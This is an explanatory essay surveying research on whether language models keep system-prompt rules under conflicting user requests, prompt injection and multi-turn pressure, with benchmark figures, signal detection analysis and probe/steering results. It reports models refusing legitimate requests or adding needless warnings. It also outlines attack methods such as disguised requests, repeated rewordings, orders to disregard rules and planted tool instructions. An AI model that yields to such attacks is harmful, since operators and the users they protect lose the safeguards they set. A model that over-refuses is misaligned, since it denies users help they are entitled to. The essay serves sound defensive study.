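The small differences between IH-Benchmark's five runs indicate that some requests are much more likely than others to make a model break a rule. One kind of rule, tested in 70 scenarios, lets the model call a tool only with permitted inputs. DeepSeek V3.1 broke it 23.4% of the time. If every scenario had that same chance of failure, luck alone would make the score vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 5.1 percentage points, but the actual figure was 1.9. The same calculation gives 5.2 points for Qwen 3 235B, compared with an actual 2.2, and 4.3 for Kimi K2.5, compared with an actual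 1.6.

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 each had the same score in all five runs, equivalent to two and three failures out of 70 respectively. The same few requests probably failed each time. This evidence is indirect and comes from one kind of rule, but it fits the account that requests differ widely in difficulty. It also suggests that resending one of these requests unchanged would seldom help, so a user would need to change it.

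#### Open challenges and ordinary-looking requests

IH-Benchmark measures the effect of one such change. In half of its request types, the user openly asks the model to break the rule, for instance by telling it to say a forbidden word. In the other half, the user makes an ordinary-looking request that leads to the same violation, such as a question whose natural answer contains the word. Average compliance was 85.8% for the open requests and 83.1% for the ordinary-looking ones.

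The difference is small on average but fairly consistent, with lower compliance for ordinary-looking requests in 28 of the 32 configurations. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 fell from 96.3% to 86.3%, so its violation rate nearly quadrupled. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95.5% to 89.2%. Compliance rose in the other four configurations, including Qwen 3 235B, which went from 52.1% to 57.9%. Those four were among the five that complied least under open challenge. Perhaps these models tend to carry out any direct command, so a request that doesn't command the violation is less likely to cause it.

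The comparison may understate how effective disguised requests are, because a model can sometimes answer an ordinary-looking question without using the forbidden word or detecting any conflict, and the test counts that as a pass. The requests were also written in advance, and McCauley and colleagues tested only single user turns, whereas a prompt golfer rewords the request after reading each refusal.

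#### Hardening the rule

Hardening means adding text to a system prompt to make its rules harder to override. McCauley and colleagues wrote each rule at three levels of strictness and compared them on 99 shared scenarios, using open challenges only:

| System prompt | What counts as a pass | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | Keeping the rule | 78.3% |
| Rule plus clauses against attempts to override or evade it | Keeping the rule | 93.2% |
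| As above, plus a scripted refusal | Keeping the rule and giving the scripted refusal | 85.0% |

The extra clauses cut the average violation rate from 21.7% to 6.8%. Weak models gained the most percentage points, with Qwen 3 235B's score rising from 33.1% to 70.6%. Grok 4.20 with reasoning, already at 96.4%, didn't improve. The overall average of 84.6% mixes all three levels, so it overstates how well models follow a plain rule and understates how well they follow one with the right clauses.

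In the third figure, a model that kept the rule but declined in its own words counts as a failure, though it would have passed at the level below. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, but the published scores don't show how many of those failures broke the original rule, so the drop doesn't show that a still stricter prompt backfires. An operator who only wants the chatbot to stay on its topic may not care about the exact wording of the refusal.

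Hardening worked less well against ordinary-looking requests than against open challenges. Across all available scenarios, the added clauses raised compliance from 78.4% to 93.1% for open challenges and from 76.7% to 89.4% for ordinary-looking requests. Under the hardened prompt, models broke the rule about one and a half times as often on ordinary-looking requests. This would make sense if the clauses mainly help a model resist pressure, because ordinary-looking requests don't apply any obvious pressure. Compliance can also rise because a model refuses all kinds of requests more readily, so an operator needs to check how it handles legitimate requests too.

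#### What the scores leave out

Resisting prompt injection and resisting users are related but separate abilities. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool, average compliance with the system prompt was only 69.6%. Grok 4.20 with reasoning complied in 61.2% of those tests, compared with 92.7% when the instruction came from a user. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. They never followed an instruction planted in tool output, but they broke the system prompt's rules for users in 9.8% and 6.9% of tests, respectively. These models may well treat tool output as data, but they can't treat a customer's message that way because their job is to do what customers ask.

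McCauley, Kan and Martin work for HiddenLayer, a security company that may benefit from concern about such failures. But most of their scenarios use simple automatic checks, which leave little room for bias. A bigger limitation is that the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The scenarios also come from templates and don't show how often real customers make such requests.

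### Position, role and label

Unlike a user's message, a system prompt comes first, has the system role, and reads like a policy. Any of these differences could explain why a model obeys or ignores it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these differences by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model.

Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the 1,080 scenarios from a guide, and the researchers reviewed them. Each scenario contains incompatible instructions, such as different naming styles for the same data or different places to save a file. The instructions came from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result or a saved note. The researchers ran 14 open-weight models, most both with and without reasoning, and used code to score nearly 1.9 million replies. The percentages below cover only replies that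 followed one of the competing instructions.

| Model family | Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | Later line wins when neither is the operator's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% | 69% to 89% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% | 60% to 81% |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% | 51% and 58% |

The Qwen 3 models mostly follow whichever instruction came last. The user's message normally comes after the system prompt, so the operator is at a disadvantage even if the user hasn't reworded the request. OpenAI trained its two open-weight gpt-oss models to rank the operator's message above the user's, and they usually follow the operator. The training may be the cause, although the two families also differ in chat format and other respects. Researchers who probed models' internal activity have also sorted models into groups, in their case three.

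The gpt-oss models often took no action, which affects how their figures should be read. Counting every usable reply, the larger model followed the operator's line 51.0% of the time instead of 75.7%, and the smaller one 34.6% instead of 62.9%. Inaction might be harmless when the operator's rule prohibits something, but not when it requires something.

To separate the effect of the role from that of the text, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's line either in the real system message or in an ordinary user message that labeled it as operator policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real system message did worse for every model, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The researchers point out a flaw in this comparison. The chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system message, so moving the operator's line to a user message separated it from those descriptions.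 In formatting tasks, which had no tools, the drop disappeared, and the real system role helped gpt-oss by 11 to 14 points. These results suggest that a system message doesn't reliably protect a rule in these models, and that its effect varies with the task.

Order had the opposite effect inside a single message. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, compared with 23% to 63% when the same lines came in separate messages. In the tests where both lines were in the system message, the models followed the second at most 36% of the time. If an operator tries to fix a problem by adding a line to a long system prompt, and that line contradicts an earlier one, these models will probably follow the earlier one.

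In two-way conflicts, the researchers' keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies pointed out the conflict or hedged. An operator therefore can't rely on a chatbot's replies to show when it has followed a user's request over a system rule.

These tests probably exaggerate how weak an ordinary prohibition is. Most of the instructions were single lines about arbitrary choices, with nothing to suggest that the operator's choice mattered. In IH-Benchmark, the larger Qwen 3 model followed system rules in 60.4% of conflicts with user requests, far above the rates in the table. But short prompts can also overstate how well a model follows the operator. When Laddha and colleagues placed the instructions inside realistic text, including an operator prompt of about 200 words, gpt-oss followed the operator's line 15 to 30 percentage points less often. For Qwen models, the rate sometimes rose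 and sometimes fell.

### Which step fails

In a real chat, a user may make a request that conflicts with the system prompt only after a long, harmless conversation. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, took conflicts from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system rule and the user's conflicting request. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models generally broke the system rules more often when more exchanges came in between, especially when the rules were about formatting.

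For each violation, a judge model read the written reasoning to find the earliest step that had gone wrong. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes the sorting program. If its reasoning never mentions the limit to products, the chatbot failed to identify the rule. If the reasoning mentions the limit but concludes that the customer's wishes come first, the chatbot failed to resolve the conflict. If the reasoning concludes that the limit applies but the chatbot writes the program anyway, it failed to carry out the decision.

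All three kinds occurred, and the mix depended on the model and the task. On formatting rules with no inserted exchanges, Qwen mostly recognized the rule but gave priority to the wrong instruction. With more exchanges, it increasingly failed to mention the rule. In tests where the system prompt contained a secret, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures came at the last step. In one such failure, a user asked a model to describe its instructions in another form. The model's reasoning noted that the reply must not contain a certain code, but its description included the code.

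A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reaches its answer, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as diagnostic evidence. Still, the distinction matters in practice, because repeating a rule near the end of a conversation could help a model that has lost track of it but would do less for one that has stated the rule correctly and then broken it.

In a separate test, Gemma could recognize that a request conflicted with a system rule but often broke the rule anyway. One of about ten lines in the system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user's final message asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. Gemma stayed in English 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange came before the request, but never when there were eight. Yet when the researchers asked Gemma whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly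 however long the conversation was.

One rule and one request can't establish a general rate, and models may have especially strong habits about translation. But the result runs against a simple reading of Wolf and colleagues' theorem for conversations, in which a model's earlier well-behaved replies make it harder to lead astray. Here, compliance with the rule was lower after a longer history of ordinary replies. The theorem leaves out the possibility that a model gives an instruction less weight as it gets further back in the conversation.

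Since the models could recognize conflicts when asked, Kariyappa and Suh had them check themselves during the conversation. In one method, the model checks the user's message for a conflict while it starts on its reply, and starts again with a warning if it finds one. In the other, it reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if needed. On long conversations with formatting rules, reviewing the draft cut violations by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In a test on Gemma, reviewing the draft increased the typical response time by 48%, and checking the message increased it by 17%. Claude also raised needless warnings on 12% to 14% of formatting requests that were compatible with the system rules.

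The researchers then ran a test much closer to prompt golfing, in which an attacking model had up to eight attempts at breaking each of 160 system rules. After every failure, it was shown the reply and whether the rule had held. The checks helped less against these attacks. On GPT-5.3, checking the message reduced successful attacks by 45%, and reviewing the draft reduced them by 30%. The message check had flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, so in those cases the model broke the rule despite a warning. The draft review, by contrast, often failed by accepting a reply that broke the rule.

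## Experiments that change the wording of the system prompt

In IH-Benchmark, adding clauses against evasion to the system prompt cut the average violation rate by about two thirds. That figure alone doesn't show whether such clauses would make the shop's chatbot better at telling off-topic requests from legitimate ones or just make it refuse more of everything, including the question about which laptop can run a programming tool.

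*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) examined how safety prompts work. These are system prompts meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They might help the model recognize such requests, or they might only make it more likely to refuse the ones it already recognizes. The difference matters for prompt golfing because a reworded request is often a forbidden one made to look acceptable. Better recognition would help the chatbot catch these requests. A greater readiness to refuse would also stop some of them, but it would turn away more customers with legitimate requests.

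### Signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. For a chatbot, "yes" is a refusal. A hit is a refusal of a request that the model should refuse, and a false alarm is a refusal of a request that it should answer. H is the hit rate, the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. Two numbers then describe the model's behavior:

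d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability, d', measures how well the model's refusals separate the requests it should refuse from those it should answer. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model refuses regardless of the request, and a lower value means more refusals.

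The formulas assume that each request gives the model some amount of evidence for refusing. The evidence from forbidden requests follows a bell curve, and the evidence from legitimate requests follows another of the same width, centered lower. The distance between the two centers is d'. The model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold, and c is that threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centers.

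Suppose the shop tries two new system prompts, with these invented results:

| System prompt | Off-topic requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| First rewrite | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Second rewrite | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

The first rewrite only lowered the threshold for refusing requests, so the chatbot now turns away almost a third of its legitimate questions. A shop that tests only off-topic requests would miss this and find the two rewrites equally good.

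### Clearer prompts mostly move the threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt. They tested eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking about unclear ones, or putting higher-level instructions above lower-level ones. They wrote each priority at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit prompt gave conditions for applying it, and the most detailed prompts also gave instructions for other or uncertain cases. They used three wordings for each combination of priority and clarity level, for a total of 72 system prompts.

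Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, under every system prompt. The requests came from HarmBench and from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. To save money, three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were tested on only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest.

| Clarity of the prompt | c | d' | Unsafe requests refused (implied) | Safe requests refused (implied) |
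|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with a fallback | 0.363 | 2.41 | 80% | 5.8% |

We can calculate the implied rates from z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. For the vague prompts, z(H) is 1.18 − 0.506 = 0.674, a hit rate of 75%, and z(FA) is −1.686, a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. These rates are illustrative because they are calculated from averages, and the models differ widely, so their actual average refusal rates may be somewhat different.

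The criterion c fell significantly at each step, and 12 of the 13 models refused more readily under explicit prompts than under vague ones. The small differences in d' were not statistically significant (p = 0.136). If d' had stayed at 2.36, the fall in c alone would have raised refusals of unsafe requests from 75% to 79% and of safe ones from 4.6% to 6.1%. These rates are close to those under the most detailed prompts, even though several of those prompts include instructions to answer clearly safe requests or warnings against needless refusals.

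The prompt's priority also affected the criterion (c) more than discriminability (d'). Prompts that put refusal first had the lowest average criterion, 0.302, and those that put direct answers first had the highest, 0.553. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt put refusal first. Priority had a small effect on d', which was 2.46 for prompts that put direct answers first and 2.25 for those that demanded sufficient evidence, but the direction of such differences varied from model to model.

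The choice of model mattered far more than any change of wording in the study. Among the ten models that answered all 850 requests, average d' ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. If both models refused 4.6% of safe requests, the formulas imply that the Llama model would refuse about 24% of unsafe ones and Gemma about 91%. An operator who needs better discrimination probably has to choose another model or add a check outside the prompt.

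#### What this means for a reworded request

In signal detection terms, disguising a request lowers the evidence for refusing it. Suppose a user rewords an unsafe request so that the evidence drops by one standard deviation. With the averages above, the model's chance of refusing falls from 75% to 37% under a vague prompt and from 80% to 44% under the most detailed one. The detailed prompt makes up for only a small part of the drop. To get back to 75% under the vague prompt, the operator would have to lower the threshold for refusing by a full standard deviation, and the model would then refuse about 25% of safe requests.

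Repeated attempts also reduce the advantage of a more detailed prompt. If each rewording independently had the average chance of avoiding a refusal, at least one of five attempts would succeed 76% of the time under a vague prompt and 67% under the most detailed one. Both figures are probably too high, because some requests are much harder than others, but the benefit of the more detailed prompt is modest either way.

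These tests concern harmful requests, which developers already train models to recognize, so a system prompt can add little about what is harmful. But a model cannot know from training that a particular shop wants to discuss only its own products. Without a system prompt, the chatbot cannot tell the shop's forbidden requests from its permitted ones, so stating the rule must improve discriminability. Describing the difficult cases, such as questions about software for a laptop in the catalog, may improve it further. I expect Gupta and Tanwisuth's result to apply mainly to additions that repeat or stress a rule without adding detail about what it covers.

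#### How far to trust the measurements

There is little evidence on the newest models because all 13 models had only 28 requests in common. Eight of those were unsafe, so a single unsafe request can change the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The main result holds without these models. Among the ten open-weight models with full data, clarity explained 26% of the variation in c that remained after accounting for the model and the prompt's priority, but only 0.2% of the corresponding variation in d'.

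An automated judge, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the replies without access to the requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth had one person label 105 replies from the frontier models, and the final automated labels matched 68.6% of the time. Two thirds of the mismatches involved safe help, where a reply declines the harmful part of a request but offers a safe alternative. The judge matched the person's label on only 5 of the 27 replies marked as safe help. It matched 18 of the 21 marked as refusals, but it also labeled six cases of safe help as refusals.

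The analysis counts only outright refusals as refusals, so safe help and clarifying questions count as non-refusals. When a model answers an unsafe request with a safe alternative, its hit rate falls although nothing has gone wrong. A prompt could therefore make a chatbot safer in ways that d' doesn't capture. For example, prompts that put clarification first raised clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4% of all replies.

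Prompts about the instruction hierarchy raised the share of replies that openly put higher-priority instructions first from 1.3% to 9.1%. But the judge had only the reply, so it could not check whether the model had resolved the conflict correctly. IHEval did check this and found that a general statement of the hierarchy made no noticeable difference, so it may be easier to get a model to mention the hierarchy than to follow it.

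### Adding more rules

Operators often respond to a failure by adding another rule, as xAI did with Grok 4. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customized versions of ChatGPT, and from HuggingChat, a similar service. The prompts they used contained an average of 5.1 guardrails, counting any instruction that a model can clearly pass or fail, such as a restriction or a required phrase or format.

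One experiment measured the effect of extra rules by adding between 1 and 20 of them to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required specific text under specific conditions. Prearranged messages then triggered each rule in turn, without any attempt to mislead the model. A run passed only if the model followed every rule in the same conversation. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, did reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew.

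Multiplying probabilities explains much of this decline. If a model follows each rule with probability *q*, and a failure on one rule doesn't affect the others, it follows all *k* rules with probability *q^k*. At *q* = 95%, it follows all of five rules 77% of the time, but all of 20 rules only 36% of the time. To follow all 20 rules 90% of the time, it would need a *q* of about 99.5%.

#### Newer models

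Mu and colleagues also built a benchmark called RealGuardrails from 14 of the real prompts. In one test case, the system prompt describes an assistant that writes sales emails and must not engage with other topics. The user asks it to email Apple's chief executive for help canceling a subscription. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email, while GPT-4o explained that it could help only with sales. The request is for an email but is off-topic, much as a prompt golfer might ask for something forbidden in a permitted format.

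OpenAI later ran the same tests on GPT-5-Mini, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, report:

| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests, some of which conflict with the system prompt | 65.3% | 83.3% | 82% |
| Conversations full of examples from an unrelated task | 54.6% | 81.5% | 88% |
| Precise rules in the system prompt, with no conflict | 78.1% | 93.8% | 92% |

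GPT-5-Mini did much better than GPT-4o, but on two of the three tests it was no better than o3-mini. Different teams produced the figures, so differences of a point or two mean little.

More recent models still struggle as the number of rules grows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 12 simultaneous writing rules, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule in at least half of its replies until there were seven rules. Claude 4.7 Opus reached that limit at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models reached it at three or fewer. The experiment didn't test whether a system prompt takes priority over a user's request.

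*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used easier rules, mostly about words to include or avoid, and far more of them. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of replies with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 92% of replies with 10 rules, 31% with 40 and 2% with 80.

Having more rules to break explains only part of this drop. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in a list of 40 as in a list of 10, it would have produced perfect replies about 77% of the time with 40 rules (0.94 to the fourth power), not 24%. The extra rules were, if anything, easier than the first few, so the model seems to follow each rule less reliably as the list grows.

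The format of the rules made little difference to most models. Eliav compared bulleted lists, plain text, prose and tables, and none was reliably best. Putting the rules in the system prompt was not reliably better either. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message helped two models, hurt two, and made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

#### Does a long prompt weaken the rule that matters?

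A customer who wants a sorting program needs only one of the shop's rules to fail, so the reliability of that rule is more relevant to prompt golfing than the share of replies that follow every rule. Vasileva found that each added rule reduced the average pass rate for individual rules to about 92% of its previous level. For Claude 4.7 Opus, the figure was nearly 98%.

Compliance with rules about structure, which a model must keep track of throughout its reply, fell about twice as much per added rule as compliance with rules about words. It hardly fell for rules that required only a yes-or-no decision. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews similar experiments by Mittal, in which a demanding parallel task badly weakened some formatting requirements but had little effect on prohibitions. The shop's rule that its chatbot discuss only its own products is a prohibition, and deciding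 whether a question is off-topic is close to a yes-or-no decision, so the rule may survive a long system prompt better than one about length or layout. However, none of these experiments included a user trying to break the rules.

Researchers disagree about whether rules interfere with one another. Vasileva found that failures were almost independent, so rearranging the rules or choosing different combinations would not help. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the decline to interference. In its example, obeying an instruction to reply in JSON, a strict data format, made GPT-5-mini break four of the other seven instructions.

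The two results can be reconciled, because Vasileva's software discarded combinations of rules that no reply could satisfy, whereas a real system prompt may contain rules that clash. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* had a model rewrite the list by grouping related instructions, merging duplicates and stating which takes priority when they conflict. This helped smaller models but was unnecessary for the strongest ones. An operator with a long prompt and a cheap model could therefore gain more from tidying the rules than from adding another.

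### A guardrail over several turns

Kariyappa and Suh found that rules can also weaken during a conversation without any pressure from the user. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a benchmark in which models had to keep following constraints for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% for a single constraint and by more than 38% when several applied at once.

*Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents that look at a phone's screen and propose actions on it respond when users apply pressure. In one condition, the system prompt only described a screen assistant. In the other, it also contained a guardrail, a short instruction to refuse operations that were risky, violated privacy, exceeded the agent's authority or skipped a confirmation.

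The test covered 43 harmful outcomes, such as reading out another person's identity details or changing the recovery settings on someone else's account. For each outcome, the agent received four requests, each in a new chat, and two four-turn conversations that gradually worked towards it. A reply counted as a violation if it materially advanced the harmful outcome, whether or not the system prompt contained the guardrail. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requests and judged the replies, and two researchers reviewed every verdict.

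| Violations in | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no guardrail | 40.1% | 33.7% | 76.7% |
| Single requests, guardrail | 14.5% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Conversations, no guardrail | 62.8% | 53.5% | 79.1% |
| Conversations, guardrail | 34.9% | 44.2% | 58.1% |

The guardrail reduced every model's violations in single requests. With the guardrail in place, violations were 20 to 21 percentage points more common in conversations than in single requests. For Claude and GPT, the increase was about as large without the guardrail, so it doesn't seem to have worn off. It reduced Claude's violations by about 10 points in single requests and 9 in conversations, and GPT's by about 26 and 28. Only Qwen's reduction shrank much, from about 40 points to 21. An and colleagues likewise conclude that only Qwen's guardrail became substantially less effective. That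 conclusion is uncertain, because without the guardrail Qwen already complied with 77% of single requests, which left less room for an increase in conversations.

A conversation also gives the user four chances to succeed instead of one. If GPT-5.6 Sol had faced four independent requests, each with a 14.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded about 47% of the time, compared with the actual 34.9% for conversations. The same calculation gives 66% for Claude and 84% for Qwen, also well above the actual figures. It overstates the effect of four attempts, because requests differ in difficulty and the early turns of a conversation may ask for less. Still, the extra chances alone might account for the increase. The study therefore shows that a user with four turns succeeds more often than a user with one, but not that persistence weakens the model's resistance.

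#### Requests that hide their purpose

Half of the single requests stated the harmful goal openly, and the other half presented it as a routine or urgent task. Neither kind succeeded consistently more often without the guardrail, but with it the disguised requests did better on all three models (41.9% against 32.6% for Qwen, 25.6% against 22.1% for Claude, and 16.3% against 12.8% for GPT). For Claude and GPT, the difference is only three requests out of 86, so the evidence from any one model is weak. But the direction is the same as in IH-Benchmark, where hardening also did less against ordinary-looking requests. An instruction to refuse risky operations probably helps most when the user's words make the risk obvious.

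The conversations probably understate what a determined user could do. They followed a planned escalation from a single attacking model, and An and colleagues say that such tests can't replace testing by people who adapt their approach. The researchers scored the agents' replies without carrying out the proposed actions, so some violations might have failed in practice.

The guardrail seemed to barely reduce usefulness. Across 23 harmless scenarios that resembled the harmful ones, Qwen and Claude refused none with the guardrail, and GPT refused 2.2%. But 23 scenarios are too few to show whether the guardrail made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only lowered their threshold for refusing. On single requests, GPT avoided a violation 59.9% of the time without the guardrail and 85.5% with it. If we treat every such reply as a refusal, a lower threshold alone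 could produce that improvement while raising false refusals from, say, 0.2% to about 2%. An operator would need to test hundreds of legitimate requests to notice the difference.

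## What happens inside the model when instructions conflict

A compliance test can show that the shop's chatbot wrote the sorting program, but not why. The model may have treated the customer's words as having the operator's authority, or it may have followed the customer's request for some other reason. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can try to distinguish these explanations by recording and altering the numbers it computes between the prompt and the reply.

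### Probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers called activations for every token, which later layers use. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. Here, *h* denotes the list for one token at one layer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. To predict who will win a conflict, researchers record *h* at the end of many prompts, just before the reply starts, and note whether each reply followed the system prompt or the user. The probe learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and computes

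s = w · h + b

The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If s is positive, the probe predicts that the model will follow the system prompt. If the probe predicts correctly on new prompts, the activations contain information about the outcome, but the model may not use that information when it writes the reply.

Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the behavior. Researchers choose a direction *v*, which is another list of 4,096 numbers, and replace *h* during the reply with

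h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. If the model follows the system prompt more often as α grows, and its replies still make sense, activity along that direction affects which instruction it follows.

### Predicting and changing the winner

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. They used code to check which one the reply followed. All eight open models followed either instruction more than 94% of the time when it was given on its own. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time.

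To measure the effect of the system role itself, the researchers also put both instructions in a single user message. The models fell into three groups:

| Effect of the system role | Models | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the system instruction | Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 E4B | +45, +20 and +19 points |
| Makes little difference | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 E2B | +2 and −3 points |
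| Favors the user | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B | −29, −26 and −15 points |

Gemma 3's result is unsurprising, because its chat format has no separate system role and adds the operator's text to the user's turn.

However, the comparison also splits one message into two, in addition to changing the role. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, splitting the message weakened the first line's advantage by itself, so it may explain some of the losses in the bottom row. It would also make the gain for gpt-oss-20b an underestimate, since that model too favored the first line less when the lines were in separate messages.

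Balp-Straffon and colleagues also varied how the user worded the conflicting instruction. The five versions included a plain request, a plea, a claim that the rules had changed and an order to disregard them. The order cut both Llama models' compliance with the system prompt to 2% or less, but had no comparable effect on the models in the top row. Gemma 4 31B usually followed the system prompt under every wording. A more authoritative system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points and barely affected Llama-3.1-8B. At least in these models, ordering the model to disregard the rules was most effective where the system role had the least influence.

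#### Reading the outcome

The best probe on Llama-3.1-8B predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes. Guessing would give 50%, but a classifier given only the conflict, the two wordings and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 80%, so the activations added 17 percentage points. The model almost always followed the user's instruction, but its activations still distinguished the rare cases in which it wouldn't.

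Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%, but those peaks came from activations recorded after the reply had begun or at its end, so only the Llama probe predicts the outcome before the reply begins. The signal also seems to depend on the kind of rule. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, accuracy averaged 50% on Qwen and 56% on gpt-oss-20b. These models may have no single internal signal for following the operator's instruction.

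#### Changing the outcome

The researchers tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B with four of the 41 conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and two different opening words. They trained one probe per conflict at layer 12 and averaged the four probe directions. Adding this average to the model's activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The causal evidence covers only this model and these four conflicts.

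Even there, the effect was uneven. Each conflict was tested in both directions, and compliance exceeded 65% in six of the eight cases but stayed near zero in the other two. Strong steering can also damage the replies. In one example, the system prompt required the present tense, while the user asked how to save money and wanted the answer in the past tense. The steered model switched to the future tense and told the user that they would not find any practical ways to save. The checking code counted this as following the system prompt. The figures exclude replies that broke down, for example into endless repetition, but they can include odd ones like this.

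The direction that best separated the two outcomes was a poor one for steering, and raised compliance only to 15.6%. Its formula helps to explain why:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ_system − μ_user)

The two μ terms are the average activations for each outcome, and Σ describes how the activations vary around those averages. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives extra weight to small but consistent differences. These differences are useful for prediction, but later layers may not use them.

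*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the two sets of activations are more clearly separated. This finding is compatible with Balp-Straffon and colleagues' result, though the two seem opposed, because this study examined which sets of examples yield a good steering direction under one method, while they compared several methods on the same examples.

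An earlier attempt on Llama-3.1-8B produced a less useful direction. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, compared conflicts between system and user with conflicts between two instructions in the user's message, one attributed to a majority and the other to a minority. Steering the model from the first kind of conflict towards the second shortened its reply to a simple question, whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng concluded that the direction strengthened instruction-following in general, but the test can't rule out that it only made replies shorter.

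Zeng also estimated how strongly each instruction pushed the model towards the first token of its reply. The system's instruction pushed at least as strongly as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's instruction pushed at least as strongly as the minority's in 71%. A sentence about who wants something seems to have influenced this model more than the role that OpenAI and others use to mark authority.

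### Style as a stand-in for role

That result fits a broader explanation of why wording can affect a prompt's authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models identify the speaker largely from how the text sounds, and much less from the role tags that software puts around it.

In ordinary conversations, text tagged as a user's nearly always reads like a user's, so a probe trained on such conversations might learn to detect either the tag or the style. The researchers therefore took passages of web text and placed each one under five role tags: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its reply. Only the tags differed, so the probe could learn only their effect on the activations.

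They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's. In that last case, it gave the same text only a 2% probability of being the user's. In a larger test on four open models, the probe still gave real users' messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text when they were tagged as tool output. Text in a role's usual style produced much the same activations as that role's tag, and when the style and the tag conflicted, the activations mostly matched the style.

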